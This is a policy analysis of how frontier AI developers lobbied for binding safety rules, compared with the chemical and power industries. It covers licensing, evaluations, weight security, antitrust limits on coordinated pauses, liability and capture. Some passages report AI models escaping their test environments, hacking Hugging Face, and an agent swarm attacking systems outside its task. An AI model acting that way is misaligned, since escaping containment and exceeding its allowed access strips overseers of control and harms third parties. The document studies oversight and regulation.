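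Amodei's essay proposes that a qualified third party test each model above the threshold, while the summary proposes that developers test their own models and pay at least one independent evaluator to publish a review of the results. The summary's approach gives the company more control, because the evaluator starts from tests that the company chose. The summary also suggests that policymakers could start with a lighter approach and tighten it as models improve.

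In September 2026, Amodei called for the industry to slow down, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had attacked computer systems unrelated to their assigned task. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

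Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they could check its training methods as well as its finished models. Anthropic immediately committed to this and asked governments to require it of other companies. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Some of this would need government support, because competitors can't legally make some kinds of agreements. Third, democratic governments would seek coordination with authoritarian ones. Amodei did not ask companies to stop training models.

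In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for a law. A company training a successor to its best model would have to assess the risks when training began and again when its own staff started using the model. A government agency, or a private body it licensed, would test the model and could block its release. Outside evaluators would work inside the company. If the new model was much more capable than the last one, the company might have to wait before using it to help build the next. The law would also moderate the pace of progress across the industry.

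The power to block models goes further than the June proposal because it covers training and internal use as well as release. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted a defined administrative process for these decisions, to keep them from being arbitrary or secret. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a commentary on the essay, says the proposal comes close to a license to train. Amodei had considered limiting the computing power that companies could use for research, but now preferred to block any model that reached a set level of capability without adequate safety and security. He also wanted federal law mainly to set a minimum standard, and did not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits.

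Anthropic has started following parts of the plan voluntarily. It now waits 14 days after training a frontier model before using it for research on improving later models. It also postponed its next training run from November to January.

### OpenAI's requests

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, made one of the most demanding requests early on. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license the most capable models and be able to revoke the license of a company that did not meet safety standards.

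OpenAI was less supportive of state legislation. Constantin says it opposed California's SB 53, which was much milder than licensing. In an August 2025 letter to the governor, OpenAI asked the state to treat companies as compliant if they had joined certain federal or European safety agreements.

OpenAI's position on California's SB 53 changed after a security failure. In late July 2026, two models it was testing escaped from their closed test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. OpenAI reported its incident even though the law had not required it to.

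On August 21, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. Developers would have to monitor these models for possible serious incidents. According to Constantin, OpenAI was the first major AI company to ask for changes to the law. OpenAI defined a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but apparently not a model that escaped onto the internet without attacking anyone.

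OpenAI took a similar request to Congress on September 9. *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (Shah, 2026) quotes a blog post by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, who wrote that AI-accelerated development "demands more than voluntary commitments". Lehane asked for mandatory national rules that depended on what a model could do and could change with the technology.

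Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, lists the main elements of OpenAI's request as testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluations that a model must pass before release. The last requirement could be as strict as the blocking power Anthropic wanted if a government agency decided which models passed, but it would be much weaker if the developer decided. CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* that OpenAI also endorsed a plan to make companies submit their technology to third-party safety reviews.

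OpenAI published another proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on November 30, a few hours after Amodei's essay. In it, Altman and Brockman wrote that companies should keep building smarter AI, but that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026) quotes the proposal's two principles: the limits should be "evolving", and developers should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before going beyond each successive threshold.

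In its essay, OpenAI suggests measuring progress with perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Downes, who writes about education and technology, thought the proposal amounted to no limits. That may be too harsh, since a threshold can hold back a company that can't prove its safeguards work. But somebody has to decide whether the proof is good enough, and Parekh notes that the essay gives the government no role and includes no means of enforcement. OpenAI's September request was therefore a much clearer call for binding rules.

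### State audit laws in Illinois and Massachusetts

Anthropic and OpenAI both openly endorsed Illinois's SB 315 before it passed the legislature in May 2026 (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6 as the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Carson, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). It requires an independent third party to audit developers' safety practices every year (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*).

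They disagreed about Massachusetts, where the state Senate passed a stricter measure on July 24 as part of an economic development bill. The measure would require independent evaluators to assess leading companies' frontier models for catastrophic risks at least every 120 days. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) reports that a catastrophe would mean at least 50 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The evaluators' findings would be public, but the state could not use them to stop a company from developing AI.

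Illinois and Massachusetts would give outside reviewers different jobs. Suppose a company's framework says it will ask a model 100 questions to test whether the model can help make a biological weapon. An Illinois auditor would check that the company asked the questions and made the disclosures the law requires. A Massachusetts evaluator could decide that the questions were too easy and assess the danger another way. Massachusetts would also require an annual audit much like Illinois's.

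Anthropic called the Massachusetts measure "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". OpenAI wanted states to copy Illinois instead. Donnie Fowler, OpenAI's head of state policy, compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and putting it back together. The company also warned that frequent reviews would delay models that could help defend against cyberattacks.

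With this comparison, Fowler makes the evaluations sound like a burden but also concedes that they would examine the models more thoroughly. OpenAI's concern about delay is harder to assess. The state couldn't use the findings to halt development, so any delay would have to come from conducting the reviews.

The headline of The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* indicates that Google also opposed Anthropic's position. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, notes that the state House had passed its own version, without the AI provisions, by 148 votes to 2. In early December, negotiators from the two chambers were still working on a compromise, as they had been since July 30. The bill will fail if they don't finish by January 5, 2027.

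### Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and Nvidia

The other five companies have asked for less, or made their requests earlier. Microsoft made its most detailed request in May 2023, in *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*. Like Altman, it wanted the government to license highly capable models, as well as the data centers that run them. Google disagreed the following month, telling the Commerce Department that existing regulators, not a new department, should oversee AI in their own fields.

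In 2025 the European Union published a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to show they are complying with its AI Act. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act. The act still applies to Meta even though it didn't sign the code.

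Musk has supported tougher measures than xAI's partial signature suggests. In March 2023 he signed an open letter that asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Axios reported in December 2026 that Musk, Altman and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis had all backed Amodei's September call to slow down. Backing a slowdown in general terms commits a company to much less than supporting a particular bill, as Google's opposition in Massachusetts shows.

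Nvidia is in a different position because it mainly sells chips to the other companies. Huang signed the Accord and said at the White House that "safety is how trust is earned". But Parekh describes him as opposing Amodei all year on China and open-source AI. Amodei's November plan relies on strong export controls to keep advanced chips out of China, so it would affect Nvidia even though the five principles are aimed at developers.

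### Protecting model weights from theft

Most of these requests are about what a model might do, whereas the ACC's code and the grid's cybersecurity standards are meant to keep attackers out. The closest equivalent in AI is a rule requiring developers to protect their model weights.

Anthropic has asked for binding security rules. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that companies with advanced models "must have strong security standards that protect their model weights". He wanted them to hire people to attack their systems regularly and to work with the government against the most dangerous hackers. Anthropic's legislative proposal would require a "robust security program" that covers the whole development environment and deals with threats from inside and outside the company. Each company would describe its program publicly in general terms and give a government agency the details on request.

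The summary of the proposal names well-resourced states as a threat, but it doesn't say that a company's defenses must be good enough to stop them, or whether the agency could reject a weak program. Under CFATS, a chemical plant had to get DHS's approval for its security plan and then pass an inspection. A duty to have a program and answer questions about it would be binding, but much easier to meet than the CFATS requirements.

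Amodei had already urged Congress, in Senate testimony in July 2023, to secure the AI supply chain, which he said ran from chipmaking equipment to the models on companies' servers. In November 2026, he included the security of weights in his discussion of China, as one of several measures that would let the United States regulate its own companies without losing its lead, but he did not make it one of his five principles. Under those principles, the government could still block a highly capable model that lacked security. Better protection for its weights was also one of two reasons Anthropic gave for delaying its next training run.

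OpenAI's August request used similar language for a different problem. OpenAI wanted SB 53 to require stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, so that models could not get around the company's internal controls. The aim was to contain the model, while Anthropic's proposal was mostly meant to prevent theft. Some measures would do both. For example, limiting how much data can leave a company's training computers makes it harder for a model to escape and for a spy to copy the weights. Other measures, such as background checks on employees, would help only against theft.

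OpenAI's September request to Congress, as Stanciuc describes it, did not include protection against theft among its main elements, but the company's June public policy agenda (OpenAI, 2026) puts "frontier model safety, security, and accountability" first among its safety priorities.

Microsoft may have been the first to propose a binding security requirement. In a 2023 paper, it proposed requiring data centers to meet cybersecurity and physical security standards to get a license. Anthropic has since asked for a requirement that deals directly with model weights.

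Legislators have also proposed or passed security rules before companies asked for them. SB 1047, a California bill from 2024, would have required developers to protect their most powerful models from theft and misuse. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Musk supported it. Anthropic asked for changes, then said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The governor vetoed the bill. Its opponents mostly objected to parts other than the security requirement, so their opposition doesn't show that they were against protecting model weights.

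SB 53, which California passed a year later, is weaker on this point. It requires developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights but lets them decide how strong the security should be. The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the most capable general-purpose models and the equipment they run on.

A strict rule on weights would raise a problem that chemical plants never had, because Meta and some other developers have published the weights of some of their models for anyone to download. A law could require a company to guard weights until it releases them, as SB 53's wording implies, but theft no longer matters once they are public. Legislators who wanted to keep a dangerous model's weights from people who might misuse them would also have to decide whether to let its developer publish the weights.

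The table lists the main requests and positions in order of date.

| Company | Request or position | Date | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Asked for an agency to license the most capable models | May 2023 | Yes, but Congress did not pass it |
| Microsoft | Asked for licenses for models and data centers, with security conditions | May 2023 | Yes, but Congress did not pass it |
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and two others | Committed to testing and to protecting unreleased weights | July 2023 | No |
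| xAI (Musk) | Supported California's SB 1047 | August 2024 | Yes, but the governor vetoed it |
| Meta | Refused to sign the EU's code of practice | July 2025 | The code is voluntary; the AI Act is binding |
| Anthropic | Supported transparency laws in California and New York | 2025 | Yes, both passed |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Endorsed annual audits in Illinois | By May 2026 | Yes, signed in July 2026 |
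| Anthropic | Asked for mandatory testing, power to block releases, and a security program for weights | June 2026 | Yes, if passed |
| Anthropic | Supported frequent risk evaluations in Massachusetts; OpenAI and Google disagreed | Summer 2026 | Yes, if passed |
| OpenAI | Asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and strengthen cybersecurity | August 2026 | Yes, if passed |
| OpenAI | Asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules | September 2026 | Yes, if passed |
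| Anthropic | Called for a slowdown and embedded evaluators | September 2026 | Voluntary for Anthropic; asked governments to require evaluators elsewhere |
| Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia | Signed the White House Accord | September 2026 | No |
| Anthropic | Proposed five principles for a law, including power to block training | November 2026 | Yes, if passed |
| OpenAI | Proposed evolving limits on superintelligence | November 2026 | No means of enforcement proposed |

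## Whether the same motives explain the AI developers' requests

AI developers say being careful on their own would put them at too great a disadvantage, which is close to what NERC told the Senate in 2001. But a developer that follows the rules alone could lose much more than a utility could, because a rival that ignores a slowdown might end up with the best model in the world, whereas a power company that ignored NERC's rules saved some money.

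### Whether a company can slow down alone

In early June 2026, Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the accompanying offer, in which Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier did the same and it could verify that they had. If it stopped alone, another company would become the front-runner, and if the least cautious developers caught up, everyone might be less safe.

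OpenAI had argued a day earlier that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, should set the rules. This argument is about who has the right to decide. It would hold even if no company took advantage of another's caution, so it is weaker evidence for the free-rider explanation than Anthropic's offer.

In late July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, according to Fortune (2026). Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the obstacles to a slowdown: roughly 40% of the stock market's value was tied to expectations about AI, and American labs and officials feared that slowing down alone would give China the lead.

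Kunreuther and Heal's model suggests two versions of the problem. If each company would rather slow down as long as the others do, as Anthropic says it would, a pledge that everyone can verify is enough. If each would rather keep training while the others stop, they need something like a law with penalties. Felstead sees huge incentives to cheat, because a company that broke a pause could gain a lot of market power. No lab paused after tens of thousands of people signed the open letter of March 2023, but that doesn't show which version applies, because the labs had no way to check on each other.

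David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, replied in September 2026 that companies don't need Washington's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). His challenge is fair, because nobody makes a company train its next model, and executives who thought that model might cause a catastrophe would have good reason to stop, whatever their competitors did. They give up very little by asking Congress for a law in the meantime. But Anthropic had said only that slowing down alone would achieve little, not that it needed permission to do so, and companies do need the government's help to slow down together.

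### Why companies can't simply agree to slow down

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds of agreement are illegal "per se", meaning that the court won't consider the companies' reasons. Agreements to limit output are the classic example.

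Suppose three developers agree that none of them will train a larger model until all three have passed a safety test. Even if their reasons are good, a court could see three competitors agreeing to keep products off the market. Felstead warns that a court might not accept safety as a defense, even under the rule of reason. An engineers' society once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work, and the Supreme Court rejected that argument as an attack on the Sherman Act's basic policy. A company that lost such a case could owe three times the damages. State attorneys general could also sue, even if federal officials chose not to.

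The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit. Felstead considers a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities pauses its work and notifies the other developers, which then pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who can trigger a pause, the scheme is easier to defend but still looks like coordination. A formal agreement between the companies is riskiest. The terms that would make a pause work, such as inspections and penalties for cheating, are also the best proof that an agreement exists.

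So Sacks's reply holds for a company that slows down alone, but not for several that want to do it together.

In June 2023, Anthropic asked regulators to explain how AI companies could cooperate on safety without breaking antitrust law. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have since opened a public inquiry into guidance on cooperation between competitors, and several respondents asked them to protect AI safety work. An earlier Lawfare article proposed safe harbors, which are exemptions for conduct that meets set conditions. It also proposed that the two agencies announce that they would judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason. Felstead opposes a general exemption because companies could use it to hide ordinary collusion.

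A company can want antitrust relief without wanting regulation. In 2001 the ACC asked for protection from antitrust law while opposing a binding rule. But guidance from the agencies would not stop a private lawsuit. A statute would solve the problem more cleanly because, as Felstead points out, developers would not be conspiring if they obeyed a law that required all of them to stop at a certain level of capability. Developers that sincerely want to slow down together therefore have a reason to ask for a binding rule and not only an exemption.

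### Anthropic's delayed training run

Anthropic has since moved its next training run from November to January without a law or an agreement requiring it to. A delay of some weeks costs much less than a six-month pause, so it doesn't show that Anthropic could afford to stop for long, although Sacks could cite it as proof that a company can restrain itself. Amodei also doesn't want a long stop, since he still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

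The delay does make Anthropic's request for rules more credible, because the company gave up time it could have spent on a better model. The ACC could make a similar point about the $2 billion its members spent on security before any law required it. But the spending also made the members' plants safer, and the delay also gave Anthropic time to protect its own weights.

Amodei's "Race to the Top" theory of how safety practices spread is in some tension with the need for a law. When new recruits say that a responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If this works as well as he believes, voluntary action can achieve a lot. Amodei accepts that commercial competition also pushes companies away from such practices. He notes that after Anthropic committed to letting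 evaluators work inside the company, the White House Accord recommended similar steps, but the Accord has no penalties.

Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read blog on AI, argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the only example Anthropic sets is racing towards superintelligence, which encourages everyone else to race too.

OpenAI's and Google's behavior over the next few months may provide a better test. If they also postpone training runs, voluntary restraint will have gone further than the developers' lobbying implies. If they use the time to take Anthropic's customers, the argument for a law will look stronger.

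### Federal law as a floor or a ceiling

Anthropic's position on preemption has changed over time. In 2025 Amodei publicly opposed an attempt to block state AI laws without a federal law to replace them. In June 2026 the company urged Congress not to block state rules unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, Sunil (2026) reported in *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The bill would have overridden the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, all of which Anthropic had supported (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*).

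By November 30 Amodei wanted federal law to be "primarily" a floor, with states free to go further in most areas. That is nearly the opposite of the October draft on the subjects it covered (public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting).

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, explained the draft by writing that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any AI law that didn't also limit regulation. He said that preemption should be narrow, "even scalpel-like", that the wording would change, and that the draft already left states in charge of child protection, whistleblowers and liability. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of his reply.

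This argument has some merit. Other federal proposals also offered preemption, presumably to win votes. The bipartisan draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A later Senate draft would have let the federal government block unsafe models and would also have overridden state laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Anthropic may have thought a federal law could not pass without preemption. But it changed its wording only after the leak, so it is hard to tell whether it accepted preemption reluctantly. If Congress takes up a bill without preemption, whether Anthropic supports it will be better evidence of its motives than any essay. The ACC passed a similar test in 2008, when it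 kept supporting CFATS after Congress had let states set stricter rules.

OpenAI has been more consistent in wanting national rules. In March 2025 it asked the White House for relief from state AI laws for companies that cooperated voluntarily with the federal government. The same month, Google asked for preemption of state laws on frontier models. OpenAI made a milder request in its letter to California that August, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). It asked the state to give credit for joining other safety frameworks, much as the ACC had wanted credit for work under its own code.

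Money from the AI industry has gone to both sides of the dispute over state AI laws. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz helped fund Leading the Future, a political committee that campaigns for one national framework instead of separate state laws. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which opposes overriding state laws unless Congress passes strong protections.

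OpenAI has become more willing to deal with the states. A spokesperson said in April 2026 that it would keep working with them in the absence of a federal law and hoped their laws would inform a national one. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) describes how the company negotiated over a California chatbot law named for a teenager who died by suicide after consulting ChatGPT. The law could become a national standard. A company that can't get a federal law may settle for a state law that other states copy, and OpenAI's campaign in Massachusetts for the Illinois audit fits this approach.

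The case for a single national rule is stronger for AI than it was for chemical plants. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono 2026), from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that a patchwork of state laws is costly, confusing and self-defeating. A chemical plant stays in one state, but people in every state use the same AI model. If Massachusetts blocked a model that Illinois allowed, the developer would have to cut off its Massachusetts users or withhold the model everywhere.

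So far, though, the state laws are similar. Maggie Dougherty reported in the Illinois Times that Illinois modeled its law on those of California and New York, and AEI describes all three as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The Massachusetts bill would be the first to differ much from these, and OpenAI objects mainly that the evaluations it requires are too demanding. The ACC likewise had more to fear from one strict state, New Jersey, than from differences among the others.

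### The Illinois liability bill

No chemical or power company is on record as asking for immunity from lawsuits in exchange for a binding rule. OpenAI came close to doing so in Illinois when it backed SB 3444 in the spring of 2026. State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, had introduced the bill on February 4. PPC Land called OpenAI's support a notable shift, because the company had until then mostly defended itself against restrictive bills.

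Under the bill described in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), a frontier developer would not be liable if its model killed or seriously injured 100 or more people, or did more than $1 billion in property damage, unless the developer had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. This protection covered cases in which a model helped someone make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. The developer would have to publish a safety plan, but the bill had no means of enforcing it.

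SB 3444 protected developers only against claims from the worst disasters. Suppose a developer carelessly skips a test, and terrorists use its model to make a nerve agent that injures 150 people. Under ordinary negligence law, the victims could argue that a reasonable company would have run the test. Under the bill, they would have to prove that the company acted recklessly, which usually means that it knew of a serious risk and ignored it. If the same attack injured 90 people and did little damage to property, the harm would be too small for the bill's protection to apply, and ordinary law would apply instead.

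OpenAI said that the bill would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. One could also argue that no insurer would cover losses on this scale, and that Congress had already capped damages for some companies under the SAFETY Act, though that act still lets victims recover up to the amount of the required insurance. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that intent or recklessness is an unusual standard for highly dangerous activities, where liability often doesn't depend on fault. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the bill "pretty indefensible".

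Anthropic took the opposite position on liability for damages. It opposed the bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and supported a different one, SB 3261, that would require public safety plans and incident reports. SB 3261 would also make developers liable if their models caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Amodei wrote in a November essay that complying with AI legislation "should not protect" companies from liability, and that they should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care.

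Hashim reports that Anthropic's October draft contained another kind of protection, which would have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought this would probably make it harder than under existing law to get a court order against a dangerous model. Victims could still have sued for damages after a catastrophe, but money may not have been much use to them by then.

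Companies have more reason to want such protection than they did a few years ago. The Senate draft would create a duty of care for AI companies, and a House Democrat has proposed making it easier to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

### What Anthropic's leaked draft asked for

Critics often accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argued that Amodei's fears conveniently crush his competition, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, complained that Amodei wanted the government to impose his own proposals on every frontier company. Such complaints are easy to make about anyone who proposes a rule. The leaked bill is better evidence because it shows the legislative language Anthropic was willing to request.

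Under the draft, the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court. According to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve either more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. Independent evaluators would check the models and tell the department about an imminent risk within 72 hours. A developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

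Hashim compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan had introduced in July, and found it much weaker. Evaluators would not need a license and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Andress had similarly criticized the ACC's code in 2005, saying the association had not set suitable qualifications for its outside verifiers.

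The court would also have to consider the harm that blocking a model might do to its developer, its users and the public. Calvin noticed that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model in use. The court would owe no deference to the department, whereas Section 215 requires FERC to give due weight to NERC's expertise. The department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counted as a safe model, so only Congress could have strengthened the rules. FERC can at least order NERC to write a new standard.

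Hashim credited the draft for its provisions on company security, escaped models and automated AI research, some of which improved on the FRONTIER Act. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that the draft contained "sensible policies". Cimino added that it translated the company's June framework into a bill and did not include everything Anthropic wanted. The ideas in Amodei's September essay were so new that the company was still working out how to turn them into law.

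Cimino defended the role of the courts because the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse, though he agreed that the bar should not be so high that the government could never use the power. He compared it to the emergency powers courts already have over dangerous workplaces. Mowshowitz replied that a workplace hazard is an ordinary danger, while a mistake with a frontier model might be permanent. He wanted officials to block the model first and argue later.

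Anthropic had its own reasons to fear abuse. The US government had placed export controls on its Mythos and Fable models and lifted them after the company added safeguards, according to a news item alongside Zimmermann's article. Hashim thought the draft clearly came from a company that the executive branch had targeted and that now wanted to protect itself. This motive is not among the five main explanations. It most resembles the ACC's wish to limit what DHS could demand, but the ACC worried about powers that DHS did not yet have.

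The draft bill was milder than Anthropic's public statements. In June the company said the government should be able to block dangerous releases, which the bill would make difficult. To that extent, the critics are right that Anthropic's business interests influenced the text. But capture requires a law, and Congress has passed neither this bill nor the FRONTIER Act.

### Whether the rules would hurt start-ups

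Sacks made nearly the opposite objection. In October he wrote on X that the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" because it treated any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier model. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces the post. Sacks thought some of the ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies.

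He is right that a threshold based on computing power alone would cover small companies. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, ten thousand of them would reach the threshold in about a month. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the training run would cost about $14 million. Many start-ups can raise that much, and the cost falls as chips improve.

Anthropic's June framework avoided most of this problem by also exempting companies with modest revenue and research spending. If the bill kept that exemption, it would not cover most start-ups. Cimino's reply addressed four main criticisms, none of them about the effect on start-ups. But a post on X on Anthropic's behalf, reproduced by The Code, answered the capture charge more generally, saying that the company tries hard to propose rules that slow down frontier developers and give small companies an advantage.

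That claim is plausible for a small start-up, but less so for one about to cross the threshold or for a developer that publishes its weights. A rule that lets the government block models without adequate safeguards would heavily burden open-weight developers, because users who have the weights can remove a model's safeguards. Anthropic keeps its weights private, so it would gain if the rule discouraged open competitors, whatever its reasons for proposing it.

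The two criticisms of the draft are hard to reconcile. If evaluators competed to offer cheap and undemanding audits, as Bullock predicted, the audits would not ruin many start-ups. Audits expensive enough to keep out competitors would probably also be thorough enough to find some dangers.

Research on capture in AI policy supports Hashim's worry more than Sacks's. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts were mainly concerned that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favored some goals over others. Fifteen mentioned companies' ability to set the agenda, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. The interviews record experts' beliefs and don't prove that capture has occurred, but they suggest that critics should look at the laws companies helped to weaken as well as the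 ones they asked for.

### Whether the developers saw laws coming

OpenAI's reversal on SB 53 in August 2026 looks a lot like the ACC's change of position. By then the FRONTIER Act was before Congress and the Massachusetts Senate had passed its evaluation measure, so OpenAI could reasonably expect stricter rules and want to help write them. It may also have learned something from its models' attack on Hugging Face. The timing is consistent with both explanations.

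Anthropic moved earlier. It supported SB 53 while some in Washington were trying to stop states from regulating AI, so federal pressure does not explain its support. Its motive for publishing a detailed framework in June 2026 is less clear, because the framework appeared within a week of the Obernolte–Trahan draft. Hashim also argued that stronger state laws were imminent in October, and that passing Anthropic's bill could have prevented them. A company that expected stronger state laws would have had the same reason to support a mild federal law as the ACC had in 2003.

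Amodei's November principles don't fit that account, since he asked for the government to have the power to block training and for states to keep most of their authority. But he has not yet turned them into a bill, and publishing an essay is less risky than giving lawmakers a bill they might pass.

### How AI differs from chemicals and power

Durbin had to speak for 128 companies and Cook for a whole industry, while only a few firms build frontier AI and each can lobby for itself. Disagreements among the AI firms are therefore more revealing. Their small number also slightly weakens the free-rider argument, because a few companies can watch one another more easily than the owners of thousands of chemical sites can. But each AI firm also stands to gain more from a rule in its favor.

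Rivals outside US law are a bigger problem for AI developers than they were for chemical makers. Chemical makers had foreign competitors too, but a careless plant abroad could not release gas in New Jersey. A foreign AI model could attack American computers, and anyone can run an open-weight model without its developer's help. Binding only American companies would therefore remove only part of the danger, and might put those companies behind foreign rivals. NERC solved its cross-border problem by including Canadian companies. The nearest equivalent for AI is an incident hotline with China, which Amodei welcomed but which imposes no binding rules.

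Utilities could expect customers to pay for compliance, because Congress told FERC to let them recover prudent costs. AI developers have no regulated rates and can raise prices only if competitors don't undercut them, so it's harder to explain their requests as a way of passing on costs they were already paying. This is some evidence that they are sincere, at least when they ask for expensive rules that would bind themselves.

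Congress also has no settled standard to enact for AI. NERC had a full set of reliability rules in 2005 and the ACC had its code, but each AI developer has written its own safety framework, and nobody yet knows how to prove that a very capable model is safe. A law must therefore leave many decisions for later, and whoever makes them will have a great deal of influence. Anthropic's draft would have given much of it to evaluators whom the developers chose and paid.

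Finally, AI can do most of its harm to people outside the company that develops it. Responsible Care seems to have reduced accidents, which hurt a company's own plant, but not pollution, which mostly hurt other people. If AI follows the same pattern, companies will prevent failures that embarrass them with customers and do too little about weapons and escaped models. This strengthens the public's case for binding rules, but it explains why the companies asked for them only if they fear that one developer's disaster would turn the public against them all.

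In the table, "documented" means companies stated the aim or asked for the provision themselves. "Inferred" means their conduct fits the motive but they did not admit to it, and "contradicted" means their requests or conduct is evidence against it.

| Motive | Chemicals | Electric power | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping free riders | Documented in the ACC's testimony, but contradicted by its campaign against a binding law in 2002 | Documented in NERC's complaints about rule-breakers | Documented in Anthropic's offer to slow down if others verifiably did |
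| Displacing state law | Documented in the ACC's request of June 2006 | Contradicted: NERC's bill left most state powers in place | Documented for OpenAI and for Anthropic's October draft; contradicted by Amodei's November essay |
| Liability cover | Documented for secrecy; inferred for lawsuits | Contradicted: utilities backed enforceable rules without a compliance defense | Documented for OpenAI in Illinois; contradicted for Anthropic on damages |
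| Writing the rules to suit themselves | Inferred from the ACC's resistance to official control of chemical processes | Documented for NERC's wish to keep its role; inferred for keeping out new competitors | Inferred from the weak blocking power and self-certified evaluators in Anthropic's draft |
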